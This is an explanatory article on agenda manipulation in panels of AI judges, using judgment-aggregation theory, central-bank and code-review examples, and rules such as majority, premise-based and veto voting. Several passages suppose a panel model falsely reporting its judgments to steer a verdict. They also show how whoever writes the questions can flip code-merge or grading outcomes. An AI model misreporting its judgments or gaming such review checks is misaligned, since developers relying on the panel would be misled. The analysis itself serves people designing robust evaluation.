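# Procedural safeguards against agenda manipulation in panels of AI models

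## How can the choice of questions change an AI panel's verdict?

A panel of AI models is a group of models that judge the same matter separately. A program or a person then combines their judgments into one verdict. The members are usually large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers use panels to grade other models' answers and to review computer code, mostly because a single model has biases that different models may correct.

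A panel's verdict depends on its members' opinions, the procedure that combines their answers, and the questions they are asked. When a panel judges several connected questions, whoever chooses the questions can sometimes turn a yes into a no without any model changing its opinion. Changing a collective verdict in this way is called agenda manipulation.

Lawyers, economists and philosophers worked on this problem in courts and committees long before panels of AI models existed. Their field, judgment aggregation, studies how a group can form collective judgments on connected matters. Dietrich and List (2026) note in *Collective intelligence through aggregation* that the same difficulties arise when combining the inputs of several AI agents.

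### Who writes the questions

Panels take several forms. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), a test for AI models, uses three judges (GPT-5.4 Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). Each judge passes or fails one assertion at a time, and the majority decides. *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) describes an earlier design, MARS, in which three models each accept or reject a piece of work and another model, the meta-reviewer, reads their reviews and makes the final decision. Microsoft offers office workers a "Model Council" that sends the same question to GPT and Claude agents and summarises where their reports agree and diverge, but does not produce a verdict.

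In the Model Council the user types the question, but in most other panels someone else has written it beforehand, often a developer in a prompt. In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) show each panel member a request, a database layout and a query that a model wrote to answer the request, and ask whether the query is correct. A single question like this leaves little to manipulate.

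A rubric is an explicit list of criteria for judging a piece of work. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, survey how people build rubrics for language models. They call a rubric "atomic" when each criterion is a minimal yes-or-no statement. For HealthBench, a test of medical answers, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria covering 5,000 dialogues. Few projects can afford that, so language models now write many rubrics, some of them at the moment of judging. In other projects, a model drafts the criteria and experts correct them.

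A coordinating model can also set the questions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a common pattern in which one model analyses a task, splits it into subtasks, hands these to other models and merges the results. No programmer fixes the split in advance. The planner in *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) also decides whether each part goes to one worker, an ensemble, a debate or a review, so one model chooses both the questions and part of the procedure for answering them. Panel members can also write the questions themselves. In *Language Model Council* (Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2024), 20 models each expanded five short scenarios into full dilemmas, then answered all 100 dilemmas and judged one another's answers.

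Whoever does this work, person or program, is the agenda setter.

### Three models and a code change

Suppose three models have to decide whether to approve a change to a piece of software. They consider three statements:

- P: the tests cover the change.
- Q: the change has no security flaw.
- C: approve the change.

The team's policy is that C holds exactly when P and Q both hold. P, Q and C are propositions, which each member accepts or rejects. The agenda is the set of propositions put to the panel together with their negations, which here means P, Q, C, not-P, not-Q and not-C.

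A set of judgments is complete if it includes a judgment on every proposition on the agenda, and consistent if all its judgments can be true together. Three yes-or-no statements allow eight complete sets. The policy rules out four of them because it requires approval (C) exactly when P and Q are both true. In the remaining four, either all three statements are accepted or C is rejected along with P, Q or both.

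The models answer as follows.

| | P: tests cover it | Q: no security flaw | C: approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Model 2 | yes | no | no |
| Model 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The three rows of members' judgments on the agenda form the profile. An aggregation rule turns a profile into collective judgments. The bottom row comes from the simplest such rule, a separate majority vote on each proposition. Each model's judgments are consistent. The majority row is complete but inconsistent, because the panel has found that the tests cover the change and that the change has no security flaw, yet has declined to approve it, although its policy requires nothing else for approval.

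This is the discursive dilemma, also called the doctrinal paradox. It entered the literature through Kornhauser and Sager's work on courts with several judges. In *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*, Slavkovik (2016) retells a version about a contract. The defendant is liable if there was a contract and the defendant broke it. One judge accepts both points, another finds a contract but no breach, and the third finds no contract but thinks the conduct would have broken one. Two of the three judges accept each point, but two rule for the defendant.

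Models 1 and 2 form the majority for P, and models 1 and 3 form the majority for Q, so only model 1 accepts both. In general, if a share *a* of the members accepts one premise and a share *b* accepts another, the share that accepts both can be as low as *a* + *b* − 1. For two majorities of two thirds, that is one third. With more premises, the share that accepts all of them can fall further below the share that accepts each one. Three conditions can each win 80 percent of a large panel while only 40 percent of the members accept all three. In a rubric with ten criteria, which is not unusual, each criterion can win 90 percent while no member accepts all ten.

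None of this can happen if the members agree on everything, but in practice they disagree. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, Gemini and Claude gave different verdicts on 22.1 percent of the assertions, and Gemini was the strictest of the three judges. Differences in strictness alone are not enough. Suppose the strictest model rejected everything the middle model rejected and more, and the middle model rejected everything the most lenient one rejected and more. Every majority verdict would then match the middle model's, and that model's judgments are consistent. The dilemma requires members that each reject something the other accepts, as models 2 and 3 do.

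### Five rules for combining the answers

Since separate majority votes can contradict each other, theorists have proposed many other rules. Five of them matter for panels of models:

- Under a premise-based rule, the panel votes on the premises (here P and Q) and derives the conclusion from the results.
- Under a conclusion-based rule, the panel votes on the conclusion alone.
- Under a sequential rule, the panel votes on the propositions one after another, and earlier results bind later ones, so that an answer which already follows from them stands whatever the members think of it.
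- A distance-based rule picks the consistent set of judgments with the fewest total disagreements with the members, counted over every member and every proposition.
- Under a veto rule, the panel accepts a listed proposition only if every member accepts it, and otherwise rejects it.

In the code example, the distance-based rule would take each of the four consistent sets, count the entries in the models' three rows that differ from it, and choose the set with the lowest count. Two sets can tie, so the rule needs a tie-breaker. Ullah and Serwadda have already tested the veto rule with panels of one to six models that accept a database query only when all members call it correct. They chose unanimity because a wrong query that the panel accepts can silently corrupt later work, whereas a good query that it rejects only goes to a human for checking.

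### The central bank

The standard illustration of agenda manipulation comes from *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation* (Dietrich, 2016). The board of a central bank decides by majority vote whether it believes certain statements about the economy, including "prices will rise". The chair wants the board to accept this statement but knows that most members reject it.

So the chair takes "prices will rise" off the agenda. In its place come two new propositions, "the economy will grow" and "if the economy grows, prices will rise". With three members the opinions might be these:

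| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices will rise (original agenda) | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| The economy will grow (new agenda) | accepts | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| If the economy grows, prices will rise (new agenda) | accepts | accepts | rejects | accepts |

On the original agenda, the board votes two to one that prices will not rise. On the new agenda, it never votes on prices, but it accepts growth and the link between growth and prices, each by two to one. Together these imply that prices will rise, so the verdict has reversed even though every member answered honestly. The new verdict is only implicit, but a bank that raises interest rates when it expects inflation will still act on it.

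The code example works the same way. If the only question is "approve?", two of the three models vote no. A developer who wants the change merged can delete that question, ask about test coverage and security separately, and let a script merge any change that passes both. The change passes each by two votes to one, so the script merges it.

Dietrich leaves the chair's motive open. The chair may want higher interest rates, or may sincerely believe that inflation is coming and want the board to get it right, so a manipulated verdict may still be true. The model also allows for limits on the setter's power. A chair cannot remove every financial topic from a bank's agenda, and may have to keep the list short. In the example, the chair also has to know how the board would vote. The setter of an AI panel can find this out easily, because anyone with access to the same models can put both lists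 of questions to them in private and keep the one that gives the preferred result.

Dietrich also proves that almost every known rule is open to this kind of manipulation, though in different ways and to different degrees.

### The setter's levers

The chair changed which propositions the board considers. Such choices are ordinary, as Anthropic's documentation for its automated reviewer, *Code Review*, shows. The service sends several agents over a proposed change to look for logic errors and security flaws, among other things, but by default it does not report missing test coverage. In the running example's terms, it checks Q and leaves out P. A team can add P with one line in a file called REVIEW.md, for instance by requiring a test for certain kinds of new code, and can use the same file to switch off whole categories of findings. The service is not strictly a panel, since each agent looks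 for a different class of problem and nobody counts votes. Its findings do not approve or block a change by themselves, but a team can have its own software block any change with a serious finding, in which case the contents of REVIEW.md can affect what gets merged.

The wording of a proposition can also change the verdict. A model can reject "The change has no security flaw" and accept "The change has no serious security flaw" without contradiction. Bundling two claims into one proposition can have the same effect. Two of the three models reject "The tests cover the change and it has no security flaw", although a majority accepts each half.

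Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, measured how bundling several items into one criterion affects scores on HealthBench Professional, a medical test with 1,135 criteria written by physicians. Some criteria award their points for meeting "at least one of the following", others for meeting "all of the following". They split each of these criteria into separate items that share the points equally, so a twelve-point criterion with three parts becomes three four-point items. Then they had the same AI grader mark the same answers again.

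Splitting the "at least one" criteria lowered scores by 8.2 to 15.9 percentage points on the conversations that contained them, depending on the grader and the model that wrote the answers. Splitting the "all of" criteria raised scores by 18.9 points on the affected conversations. A harsher or milder grader in the second round would not explain these opposite effects, because it would have moved both kinds of score in the same direction. The "at least one" scores fell because in 52 of 219 such criteria the answer met exactly one part, which earned all the points before the split and only a fraction of them afterwards.

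Over the whole test the shifts were much smaller, between about three and six points, because most conversations contain no bundled criterion. The ranking of the six models that Dixit and Hosseini compared did not change. Whoever sets the questions could therefore use bundling to push a borderline answer over a fixed pass mark more easily than to make a clearly better model lose to another. The experiment used one grader at a time, and splitting the criteria changed the scoring formula as well as the questions, so its results apply to panels only by analogy.

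The choice of which propositions count as premises is less visible. Slavkovik points out that the agenda does not specify this, so someone has to. In the code example the natural premises are P and Q, but it is also valid to infer from "do not approve" and "the tests cover the change" that the change has a security flaw. A setter who made C and P the premises would get that finding, because majorities reject C and accept P, although two of the three models found no flaw. Few people would reason in that direction about code. The natural direction is much harder to identify for statements about an economy, where growth and prices each serve as evidence for the other.

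Finally, the order of the questions can change the verdict. Under a sequential rule, a panel that has accepted P and Q may find that those answers already determine its answer to C. If it had taken C earlier, its vote on C would have counted, and the earlier answers would have determined a later one instead. Dietrich classes this as manipulation of the rule, not the agenda, because the propositions stay the same. In an AI panel, one script may well set both the questions and their order, so whoever edits it can change both.

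### Misreporting and sensitivity to presentation

A member can also distort the verdict by misstating its own judgment to change the outcome, which is called strategic reporting. Suppose the panel votes on P and Q and derives approval from the results. Model 3 judges the tests inadequate but predicts that the others will outvote it on that point. If it falsely reports a security flaw, Q fails by two votes to one and the panel rejects the change. The agenda stays fixed here, unlike in the central bank example, where it changed and the members answered honestly. Strategic reporting and agenda manipulation can also be combined, because the agenda setter's choice of questions determines which votes are worth misreporting.

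Dietrich's analysis assumes that each member holds a fixed opinion on every proposition, whatever else is on the agenda. He notes that members without fixed opinions would create more opportunities for manipulation. Language models often don't meet this assumption. When Zhao and colleagues swapped the positions of the two answers being compared, their 20 models, all from 2024 or earlier, kept the same preference in only about half of the cases on average.

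How questions are grouped may also affect the verdict. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares giving a model one rubric criterion at a time with giving it the whole list at once and asking for a separate verdict on each item. The model judges the same propositions either way. The study treats the one-at-a-time method as primary because of halo effects, in which an impression formed on one criterion influences the judgment of the next.

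The distinction matters for choosing a safeguard. If a model's answer to a question changes with the question's position or the questions around it, a better model or repeated questioning might fix the problem. In the central bank case, every member already answers each question consistently, so more consistent members would not help.

An auditor can tell the cases apart by giving the same models both versions of the agenda and comparing their answers to the questions that appear in both. If those answers match but the verdicts differ, the agenda caused the difference. If the answers differ, the cause is sensitivity or misreporting, and the auditor cannot tell which from the votes alone. A single published verdict is not enough for this comparison because it covers only one version of the agenda.

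A changed verdict doesn't prove that anyone meant to change it. The physicians who wrote "at least one of the following" into their criteria were probably describing good medical practice, and Dixit and Hosseini note that the bundled version may be exactly what an author intended. A coordinating model that splits "should we merge this?" into a question about tests and a question about security may do so only to make the work easier, but with the three models above, the split still turns a rejection into an approval.

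## Can any aggregation rule make the choice of questions irrelevant?

The three models' contradictory verdict came from separate majority votes, so an obvious remedy is a better rule for combining the answers. Dietrich showed that when an agenda has more than one question, the only rules that give complete protection against agenda manipulation either let one member decide everything or ignore the members altogether. Other rules can give partial protection, as the veto rule does for panels that work through a checklist.

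### Three standards of protection

A panel can use different rules for different agendas, for instance a majority vote when there is one question and a premise-based rule when there are three. Dietrich therefore studies an aggregation system, which specifies one aggregation rule for each feasible agenda, meaning each agenda the setter is able to choose. A question is a proposition together with its negation, and the setter can always put any single question on its own, whatever other limits apply. Every rule takes complete and consistent judgments from the members and returns complete and consistent judgments for the panel.

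Dietrich defines three standards for such a system. Under *basic* insensitivity, a proposition that appears on two feasible agendas gets the same verdict on both, so the agenda setter cannot reverse an explicit verdict. This standard does not cover the central bank case, because the chair's two agendas had no proposition in common.

*Full* insensitivity also protects verdicts that the panel only implies. An agenda settles a proposition if every complete and consistent set of judgments on the agenda implies either that proposition or its negation. For example, an agenda with P and Q also settles "P and Q", "P or Q" and anything else built from them with "and", "or" and "not". Under full insensitivity, two feasible agendas must lead to the same verdict on every proposition that both settle. Majority voting failed this standard at the central bank, because the board rejected "prices will rise"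 on one agenda, while its judgments on the other implied it.

*Focal* insensitivity applies only to judgments that all members share. If every member accepts a proposition, explicitly or by implication, the group's verdict on it must be the same under any two feasible agendas that settle it. Dietrich singles out these judgments because reversing one overrules every member.

### What each standard requires

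Dietrich proves that a system is basically insensitive exactly when it satisfies two conditions, independence and coherence. Independence means that the collective judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition. The premise-based rule violates independence. In the code example, the panel rejects C when it is the only question, but accepts it once the developer adds P and Q, because the rule then derives C from them. The models' own judgments are the same in both cases. Whenever votes on one question can affect the verdict on another, the setter can influence that verdict by adding or removing the first question.

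Independence is not enough by itself, because a system could decide C by majority when C stands alone and by unanimity when P and Q are also on the agenda. Each rule is independent, but switching between them can change the verdict. Coherence rules out such switches by requiring that, when the setter adds questions to an agenda, the new rule preserves the old verdict for at least one way the members could answer the added questions. Under independence, those answers do not affect the verdicts on the old questions, so a verdict preserved for one set of answers is preserved for all of them. The panel therefore always reaches the same judgment on C as it would if asked about C alone.

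This creates a problem for any panel that decides single questions by majority. When asked one question at a time, the three models accept P, accept Q and reject C. A basically insensitive system would have to repeat all three verdicts on the longer agenda, where they contradict each other. No rule for the longer agenda can avoid this. Under the distance-based rule, three sets of judgments tie at four disagreements each: accept everything, accept only P, or accept only Q. Each reverses one of the single-question majorities, so the agenda setter has an opportunity to manipulate the outcome however the tie is broken.

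Full insensitivity requires independence for every proposition the agenda settles, including those nobody voted on. Majority voting fails this requirement even when the agenda contains only two unrelated questions, P and Q. In the code example, only model 1 accepts both, and the panel accepts both. If models 2 and 3 had each rejected both, the panel would have rejected both. Each member's judgment on "P and Q" is the same in the two cases, but the panel's implied verdict on it differs.

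The other requirement for full insensitivity is strong coherence, which applies the coherence condition whenever a new agenda settles everything the old one did, even if it lists different propositions. Two agendas that settle exactly the same matters must therefore produce equivalent verdicts. Cariani, Pauly and Snyder (2008), in *Decision framing in judgment aggregation*, show how the premise-based rule violates this. Their example adapts the German parliament's 1991 debate about moving itself and the government from Bonn to Berlin. In an imaginary committee of three, one member wants both to move, another only the parliament, and the third only the government. If the premises are "the parliament moves" and "the government moves", each passes by two to one and both institutions go to Berlin. The committee could settle the same matters by voting on "the parliament moves" and "parliament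 and government are in the same city". The first premise would still pass, but the second would fail by two to one, so only the parliament would move.

For focal insensitivity, Dietrich assumes that when all members submit identical judgments on the whole agenda, the panel adopts them. The standard then amounts to preserving implicit consensus, which means that if every member's judgments imply a statement, the panel's judgments must imply it too. In a panel of three models, for example, every model's judgments imply the statement "model 1 is right about everything on the agenda, or model 2 is, or model 3 is". The panel's judgments can imply this statement only if the panel adopts one model's judgments in full. This is not necessarily a dictatorship, because the panel may adopt a different model's judgments in each case.

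A panel could adopt whichever complete set of judgments is most common among its members. Cariani and colleagues recommend looking at such rules because equivalent rewordings cannot affect them. In the code example, however, all three models submit different sets, and the panel can break the tie only by favouring a particular model. Cariani and colleagues prove more generally that, unless the agenda has very few basic propositions for the size of the panel, no rule that always reaches a complete verdict can both be immune to rewording and treat all members alike. Members can also manipulate any such rule by misreporting their judgments, unless it is a dictatorship.

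Some theorists doubt that a panel should respect every implicit consensus. The statement about the three models joins unrelated beliefs with "or", and it is not obvious that unanimous support for such a statement should bind the panel. Cariani and colleagues answer that the objection relies on there being a natural set of independent premises, which some problems lack. A code review usually has one, since evidence about test coverage reveals little about security. The objection is therefore stronger there than in the Berlin debate, where several pairs of questions seem equally natural.

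### Where only a dictator remains

Dietrich's impossibility results follow from combining these requirements with theorems about independent rules. A rule is dictatorial if the panel always adopts the same member's judgments. The table again covers only rules under which the panel adopts any judgments its members submit unanimously.

| Standard | Agendas on which only dictatorial rules meet it |
|---|---|
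| Basic | Strongly connected agendas |
| Basic and focal together | All agendas with more than two questions, except nested ones |
| Full | All agendas with more than one question |

Focal insensitivity alone does not force a dictatorship. If one member must decide everything on a long feasible agenda, basic insensitivity makes the same member decide everything on any shorter feasible agenda drawn from it.

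An agenda is strongly connected if a chain of conditional implications leads from every proposition on it to every other, including the negations. One proposition conditionally implies another if it entails the other when combined with further propositions on the agenda, which must be consistent with the first proposition and with the negation of the second. A separate technical condition, which most agendas meet, is that the agenda contains a contradictory set of propositions where removing any one of them makes the set consistent, and so does negating some two of them.

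The standard example is a ranking. Suppose a panel compares three answers, X, Y and Z, in pairs, as language-model judges often do. "X beats Y" conditionally implies "X beats Z", because anyone who accepts both "X beats Y" and "Y beats Z" has to accept "X beats Z". For rankings, the result in the first row of the table is Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem.

The proof shows how the links concentrate power. Say that a group of members carries a proposition if the panel accepts it when exactly those members do. Suppose group S carries "X beats Y", only its members accept that proposition, and everyone accepts "Y beats Z". The members of S must then accept "X beats Z", while everyone else is free to reject it. The panel has accepted both premises, so it must accept "X beats Z" even if only S does. S therefore carries that proposition too. Repeating this step along the chains in the agenda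 shows that a group which carries one proposition carries all of them.

Let S and T be two groups with this power. If exactly S accepts "X beats Y" and exactly T accepts "Y beats Z", the panel must accept "X beats Z", even though only the members who belong to both groups have to accept it. The overlap of S and T therefore has the same power. Because the panel must accept either a proposition or its negation, whenever the panel is divided in two, one side has this power. It follows that if a group with this power is divided in two, one part also has it, and repeating the division leaves a single member with this power.

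The result in the second row does not apply to agendas with at most two questions. In a panel with an odd number of members, any two majorities share at least one member, and that member holds exactly the judgments that majority voting produces. With three questions, the three majorities may have no member in common.

Nested agendas of any length are an exception. In a nested agenda, each proposition implies the next, as with "prices will grow by at most *k* percent" for increasing values of *k*. Suppose three board members expect inflation of 1, 3 and 6 percent. By majority vote, the board rejects "at most 2 percent" and accepts "at most 4 percent", as does the member who expects 3 percent. Majority voting on a nested agenda always reproduces the median member's judgments. If the chair adds "at most 5 percent" or removes "at most 2 percent", the other verdicts do not change. Numerical grades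 have the same structure. As Nehring and Puppe (2007) point out in *Consistent Judgement Aggregation*, a score can be broken into statements of the form "the candidate receives at least *j* points".

Majority voting is safe here only while the setter is limited to asking about thresholds on the scale. The board's verdicts imply that inflation will be above 2 and at most 4 percent, but only one member believes this. A chair who wants to avoid that conclusion can ask directly whether inflation will fall in that range, and the board will reject it two to one. On a grading scale, the setter can still choose which threshold counts as a pass.

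### The veto rule on a checklist

The agenda in the code example consists of P, Q and "P and Q", which the team's policy makes equivalent to approval. It has three questions and is not nested, so no rule except dictatorship is both basically and focally insensitive on it. But it is not strongly connected, so other rules can still be basically insensitive alone. On this agenda an acceptance can lead to a rejection, since a model that accepts P and rejects "P and Q" has to reject Q. A rejection never leads to an acceptance, even in combination with other propositions. A rule can therefore reject propositions without having to accept another.

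Under the veto rule, the panel accepts a proposition if every member accepts it and rejects it otherwise, so a setter cannot reverse an explicit verdict by adding or removing items. Model 3 vetoes P, model 2 vetoes Q, and both veto "P and Q", so the panel rejects all three. The rule is independent, because each verdict depends only on whether every member accepts that proposition. It is complete, because the panel rejects whatever it does not accept. It is consistent, because all members accept "P and Q" exactly when all of them accept P and all of them accept Q. It is non-dictatorial, because one member's no can override any other member's yes. It is coherent, because the test for a proposition is the same on every agenda. A checklist of approvals therefore escapes the Arrow-like theorem.

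The veto rule also protects the panel against one form of what Slavkovik calls a "bundling attack". If the setter joins the tests and the security question with "and", the merged item passes exactly when both parts would have passed separately.

Nehring and Puppe consider independent rules under which extra support for a proposition never hurts it and every consistent verdict is possible. On this agenda, each such rule is either a dictatorship or gives a veto to every member of some fixed group. If the panel treats its members equally, that group must be the whole panel. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Propositionwise judgment aggregation*, later showed that the result holds without the condition about extra support, provided the panel adopts any judgment that all its members share. Giving every member a veto can make a panel less accurate, because it may reject a lot of acceptable work.

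A slightly more complicated approval policy can remove the protection. Suppose a change needs good tests and clearance from either a human reviewer or a security scanner. One model believes that only the reviewer has cleared the change, the other believes that only the scanner has, and both are satisfied with the tests, so both accept approval. Under the veto rule, the panel accepts approval but rejects both kinds of clearance, which contradicts the policy. Nehring and Puppe show that on an agenda with these four propositions, only dictatorships satisfy their conditions. The same is true of a checklist that contains both "P and Q" and "P or Q".

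Even with a suitable policy, rejection may not be the right default for every proposition. Suppose the agenda contains all three of the central bank's propositions: growth, "if the economy grows, prices will rise", and rising prices. Dietrich and List read the conditional as false only when the economy grows and prices do not rise, so a board that rejected both growth and the conditional would contradict itself. The veto therefore has to work in different directions. The board accepts growth only if every member does, but accepts each of the other two propositions if at least one member does. A single member who expects prices to rise could thus commit the whole board to that view. Other readings of "if" avoid this restriction, for example one on which the conditional can be false even when the economy does not grow.

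The veto rule does not preserve implicit consensus. If one member accepts only P and another accepts only Q, both believe that at least one of the two conditions holds, but the panel rejects both, which implies that neither holds. A setter can exploit this by asking whether the change meets "at least one of the following". Both members say yes, so the criterion passes, although neither condition would have passed separately. The veto rule therefore resists bundling with "and" but is vulnerable to bundling with "or", which is the wording that some HealthBench criteria use.

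The setter can also reverse the default by replacing "The change has no security flaw" with "The change has a security flaw" in the prompt. Models 1 and 3 reject the new statement, so the panel rejects it and thereby finds that there is no flaw. With the original wording, model 2's veto led the panel to find a flaw, even though all three models held the same opinions.

To prevent this, a team has to tie the default to the proposition's meaning. It can record in advance that "no flaw" needs unanimity and "flaw" needs only one vote, and apply that rule however the prompt words the question. Dietrich's theorems assume something similar, because an agenda always contains both a proposition and its negation. The problem arises when a script applies the veto to whichever of the two appears in the prompt.

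Keeping the conclusion on the agenda sometimes exposes a reversed default. Suppose two models are satisfied with the tests but disagree about whether there is a flaw. With "has a flaw" in the prompt, the panel accepts P and finds no flaw, but rejects approval because one model vetoes it. This contradiction alerts the team. If the setter leaves out the conclusion and a script derives it, the script derives approval and the team sees no contradiction.

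Wording can also affect the choice of procedure. In two experiments on the doctrinal paradox, Bonnefon showed human participants individual judgments phrased in either positive or negative terms. The change in phrasing could reverse which procedure participants preferred for combining the judgments, and it led to large swings in the collective judgment they endorsed.

### Keeping unrelated questions apart

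Since independence is so restrictive, Lang, Slavkovik and Vesic (2016) propose a weaker property in *Agenda Separability in Judgment Aggregation*. Suppose an agenda splits into two blocks, and any consistent answers to one block are compatible with any consistent answers to the other. A rule is agenda separable if its verdict on the whole agenda always consists of the verdicts it would give on the two blocks separately. In their example, workers judge whether one photo shows Paris, partly by looking for the Eiffel Tower, and whether another shows Rome, partly by looking for the Colosseum. Their judgments about the Colosseum should not affect the verdict on Paris.

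The distance-based rule has this property. It minimizes the total number of disagreements on the whole agenda, which is the sum of the totals for the two blocks, so it can minimize each block's total separately. The ranked-agenda rule, which accepts propositions in order of their support and skips any that contradict those already accepted, also has the property, as do the rules that keep as many of the majority's judgments as possible without contradiction.

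Lang and colleagues show that the choice of questions still matters under another plausible rule, which minimizes the largest number of disagreements with any single member so that nobody is left too unhappy. Their counterexample uses the same pattern of votes as the code example. On P, Q and C alone, the three models' sets of judgments tie. Suppose the setter adds an unrelated question, such as whether the documentation is free of spelling mistakes, which models 1 and 2 accept and model 3 rejects. The rule then has a unique result, which accepts the documentation and matches model 3's judgments on everything about the code, to compensate for overruling it on spelling. A setter could therefore use a trivial question to decide whether the change gets merged.

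Separability also depends on the tie-breaker. Lang and colleagues describe two members voting on two unrelated questions, where one accepts both and the other rejects both. A badly designed tie-breaker could give "no" on each question when they are decided separately and "yes" on both when they are decided together. The tie-breaker must therefore apply the same priorities to each block as to the whole agenda.

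The property gives no protection within a block, so it does not help with P, Q and C, or with rankings, which never split into unrelated parts. Blocks that share propositions are also a problem. In one of the paper's examples, the distance-based rule rejects two shared propositions on each of two overlapping agendas. When the agendas are merged, accepting both propositions ties with rejecting both. Disagreements about them are counted in each separate agenda but only once in the merged one. Of the rules that Lang and colleagues examined, only the ranked-agenda rule and one of the rules based on keeping majority judgments passed a stricter test for overlapping agendas.

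### Fixed opinions, ties and yes-or-no answers

Dietrich assumes that members' opinions do not shift with the agenda. If they do shift, even a basically insensitive rule can return different verdicts, and the veto rule is especially fragile. Suppose five models all accept P, and a new list of questions gives each of them an independent 5 percent chance of switching to no. A single switch is enough to reverse the veto rule's verdict, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. A majority verdict changes only if three or more switch, which happens about 0.1 percent of the time. A panel whose members are sensitive to presentation may therefore get less stable verdicts from the veto rule than from majority voting, even though the veto rule has the better theoretical guarantee.

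Dietrich also rules out ties and requires a complete verdict. Relaxing these requirements makes immunity to rewording much easier to achieve. Cariani and colleagues let the panel leave matters open by reporting all the sets of judgments that tie for most common. This rule treats every member equally and gives the same result for equivalent ways of framing the questions. In the code example, though, the panel would return the three models' separate opinions. A system that has to merge or block the change would then need another way to decide, and whoever controls that step could influence the outcome.

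A panel's vulnerability to agenda manipulation also depends on whether it fixes the agenda before collecting opinions. Vannucci (2022), in *Agenda Manipulation-Proofness, Stalemates, and Redundant Elicitation in Preference Aggregation*, compares two procedures for combining rankings. In the first, members settle the agenda and then rank only the options on it. Preventing manipulation under this procedure requires independence, which leads to dictatorship if the panel also respects unanimity. In the second, members rank all admissible options at the same time as they propose an agenda. Many rules that treat members equally resist manipulation under this procedure, although they sometimes end in a stalemate.

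A panel of models could use a similar method for yes-or-no questions. It would answer every question on a long master list, combine the answers once, and let the setter choose only which results to report. All reports would come from one consistent set of judgments, so they could not contradict each other, even by implication. This does not conflict with Dietrich's theorems, because the verdict on a short agenda would depend on answers to questions outside it. But the panel would have to answer many questions whose answers may never be needed, and someone would still have to write the master list.

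The results above apply to yes-or-no judgments. Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one*, let members report probabilities instead. They require the collective probability of an event to depend only on the members' probabilities for that event, and the panel to respect unanimous certainty. On a large class of agendas, these conditions lead to a weighted average of the members' probabilities, with the same weights for every event, whereas analogous conditions for yes-or-no judgments lead to dictatorship.

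In the code example, one can treat each yes as a probability of 1 and each no as 0. With equal weights, the panel then gives P and Q a probability of two thirds each and "P and Q" a probability of one third. These probabilities are compatible, and they stay the same whichever of the three questions the developer asks. But the panel still has to turn them into a decision. If a script counts every probability above one half as a yes, the panel again accepts P and accepts Q but rejects "P and Q", and the developer can again influence the result by choosing which questions to ask.

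## Which aggregation rules are hardest to manipulate, and what do they give up?

Panel members can also manipulate a verdict by misreporting their own judgments, which is called strategic reporting. For yes-or-no questions, the rules that best resist this count the votes on each proposition separately and accept it if they reach a fixed threshold. For numbers, the median resists it far better than the average. When the questions are logically connected, a panel that uses these rules has to risk contradictions, leave some questions open or favour one answer from the start.

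### Opportunity and incentive

Under the premise-based rule, the panel approves the code change (C) because majorities find that the tests cover it (P) and that it has no security flaw (Q). Model 2 agrees that the tests cover the change but finds a security flaw, so it rejects Q and C. It can block approval by falsely rejecting P as well.

Whether model 2 gains from the false vote depends on its objective. After an honest vote, the panel agrees with model 2 about the tests but not about security or approval. After the false vote, the panel agrees with it about approval but not about the tests or security. The false vote therefore helps model 2 if its objective is agreement on the decision alone, and hurts it if the objective is agreement on the findings alone. If the objective is the total number of agreements, the false vote makes no difference, because model 2 gets one out of three either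 way.

Dietrich and List's paper on strategy-proof judgment aggregation distinguishes the opportunity to manipulate from the incentive. A member has an opportunity if the panel's verdict on some proposition differs from the member's own judgment and the member could make them match by misreporting. It has an incentive if it also prefers the new verdicts as a whole. A rule is strategy-proof if no member ever has an incentive to misreport. The theory makes a weak assumption about preferences, which is that a member likes one set of verdicts at least as much as another if the first matches the member's judgments everywhere the second does.

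A rule leaves no opportunities for manipulation exactly when it is independent and monotonic. Independence means that the panel's decision on a proposition depends only on the members' answers to that proposition. Monotonicity means that extra support for an accepted proposition never causes the panel to reject it. Under such a rule, a member trying to get P accepted can do no better than accept P.

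To see why independence is necessary, suppose two profiles contain the same votes on C but lead to different verdicts on it. If we replace one member's answers at a time to turn the first profile into the second, the verdict flips at some step, although the member whose answers changed kept the same judgment on C. That member disagrees with one of the two verdicts and could have obtained the other by misreporting its judgments on P or Q.

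The agenda setter exploits the same dependence when it adds or removes P to change the verdict on C. Preventing either kind of manipulation requires independence and a second property. Suppose a panel accepts each of two unrelated propositions whenever an odd number of members accept it. The setter cannot change either verdict by dropping the other question, but any member can reverse a verdict by switching its vote, because the rule is not monotonic. If a panel instead uses majority voting on one agenda and the veto rule on another, no member has a reason to lie on either, but the setter can still choose the rule by choosing the agenda.

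Botan, Novaro and Endriss (2016), in *Group Manipulation in Judgment Aggregation*, point out that the theorem covers every preference of the kind described above, and that under a narrower assumption about preferences, some odd rules are also immune to manipulation. Suppose the panel accepts both P and Q if member 1 accepts P, and otherwise rejects both. This rule is neither independent nor monotonic. But if member 1 cares only about how many propositions it and the panel agree on, it never gains by lying. When its answers to P and Q differ, it agrees with the panel on exactly one of them whatever it reports. Botan and colleagues show that there are no such exceptions among rules that treat all propositions alike and do not favour a statement over its negation.

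### Caring about the reasons or the outcome

The premise-based rule is safe from manipulation if members care only about the reasons. The panel decides each premise by a separate majority vote, so a false answer on one premise can only push the finding on that premise away from the member's own judgment, and has no effect on the others. Members that care about the outcome, however, can gain by answering falsely.

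Suppose all three models vote only to influence whether the panel approves the change. Models 2 and 3 then do best to reject both premises, and model 1 to accept both. Each premise fails by two votes to one, and the panel rejects the change, as it would have under the conclusion-based rule. But the panel has also recorded that the tests are inadequate and that the change has a security flaw, although a majority of the models privately judged otherwise on each point. A developer who relied on that record would try to fix both.

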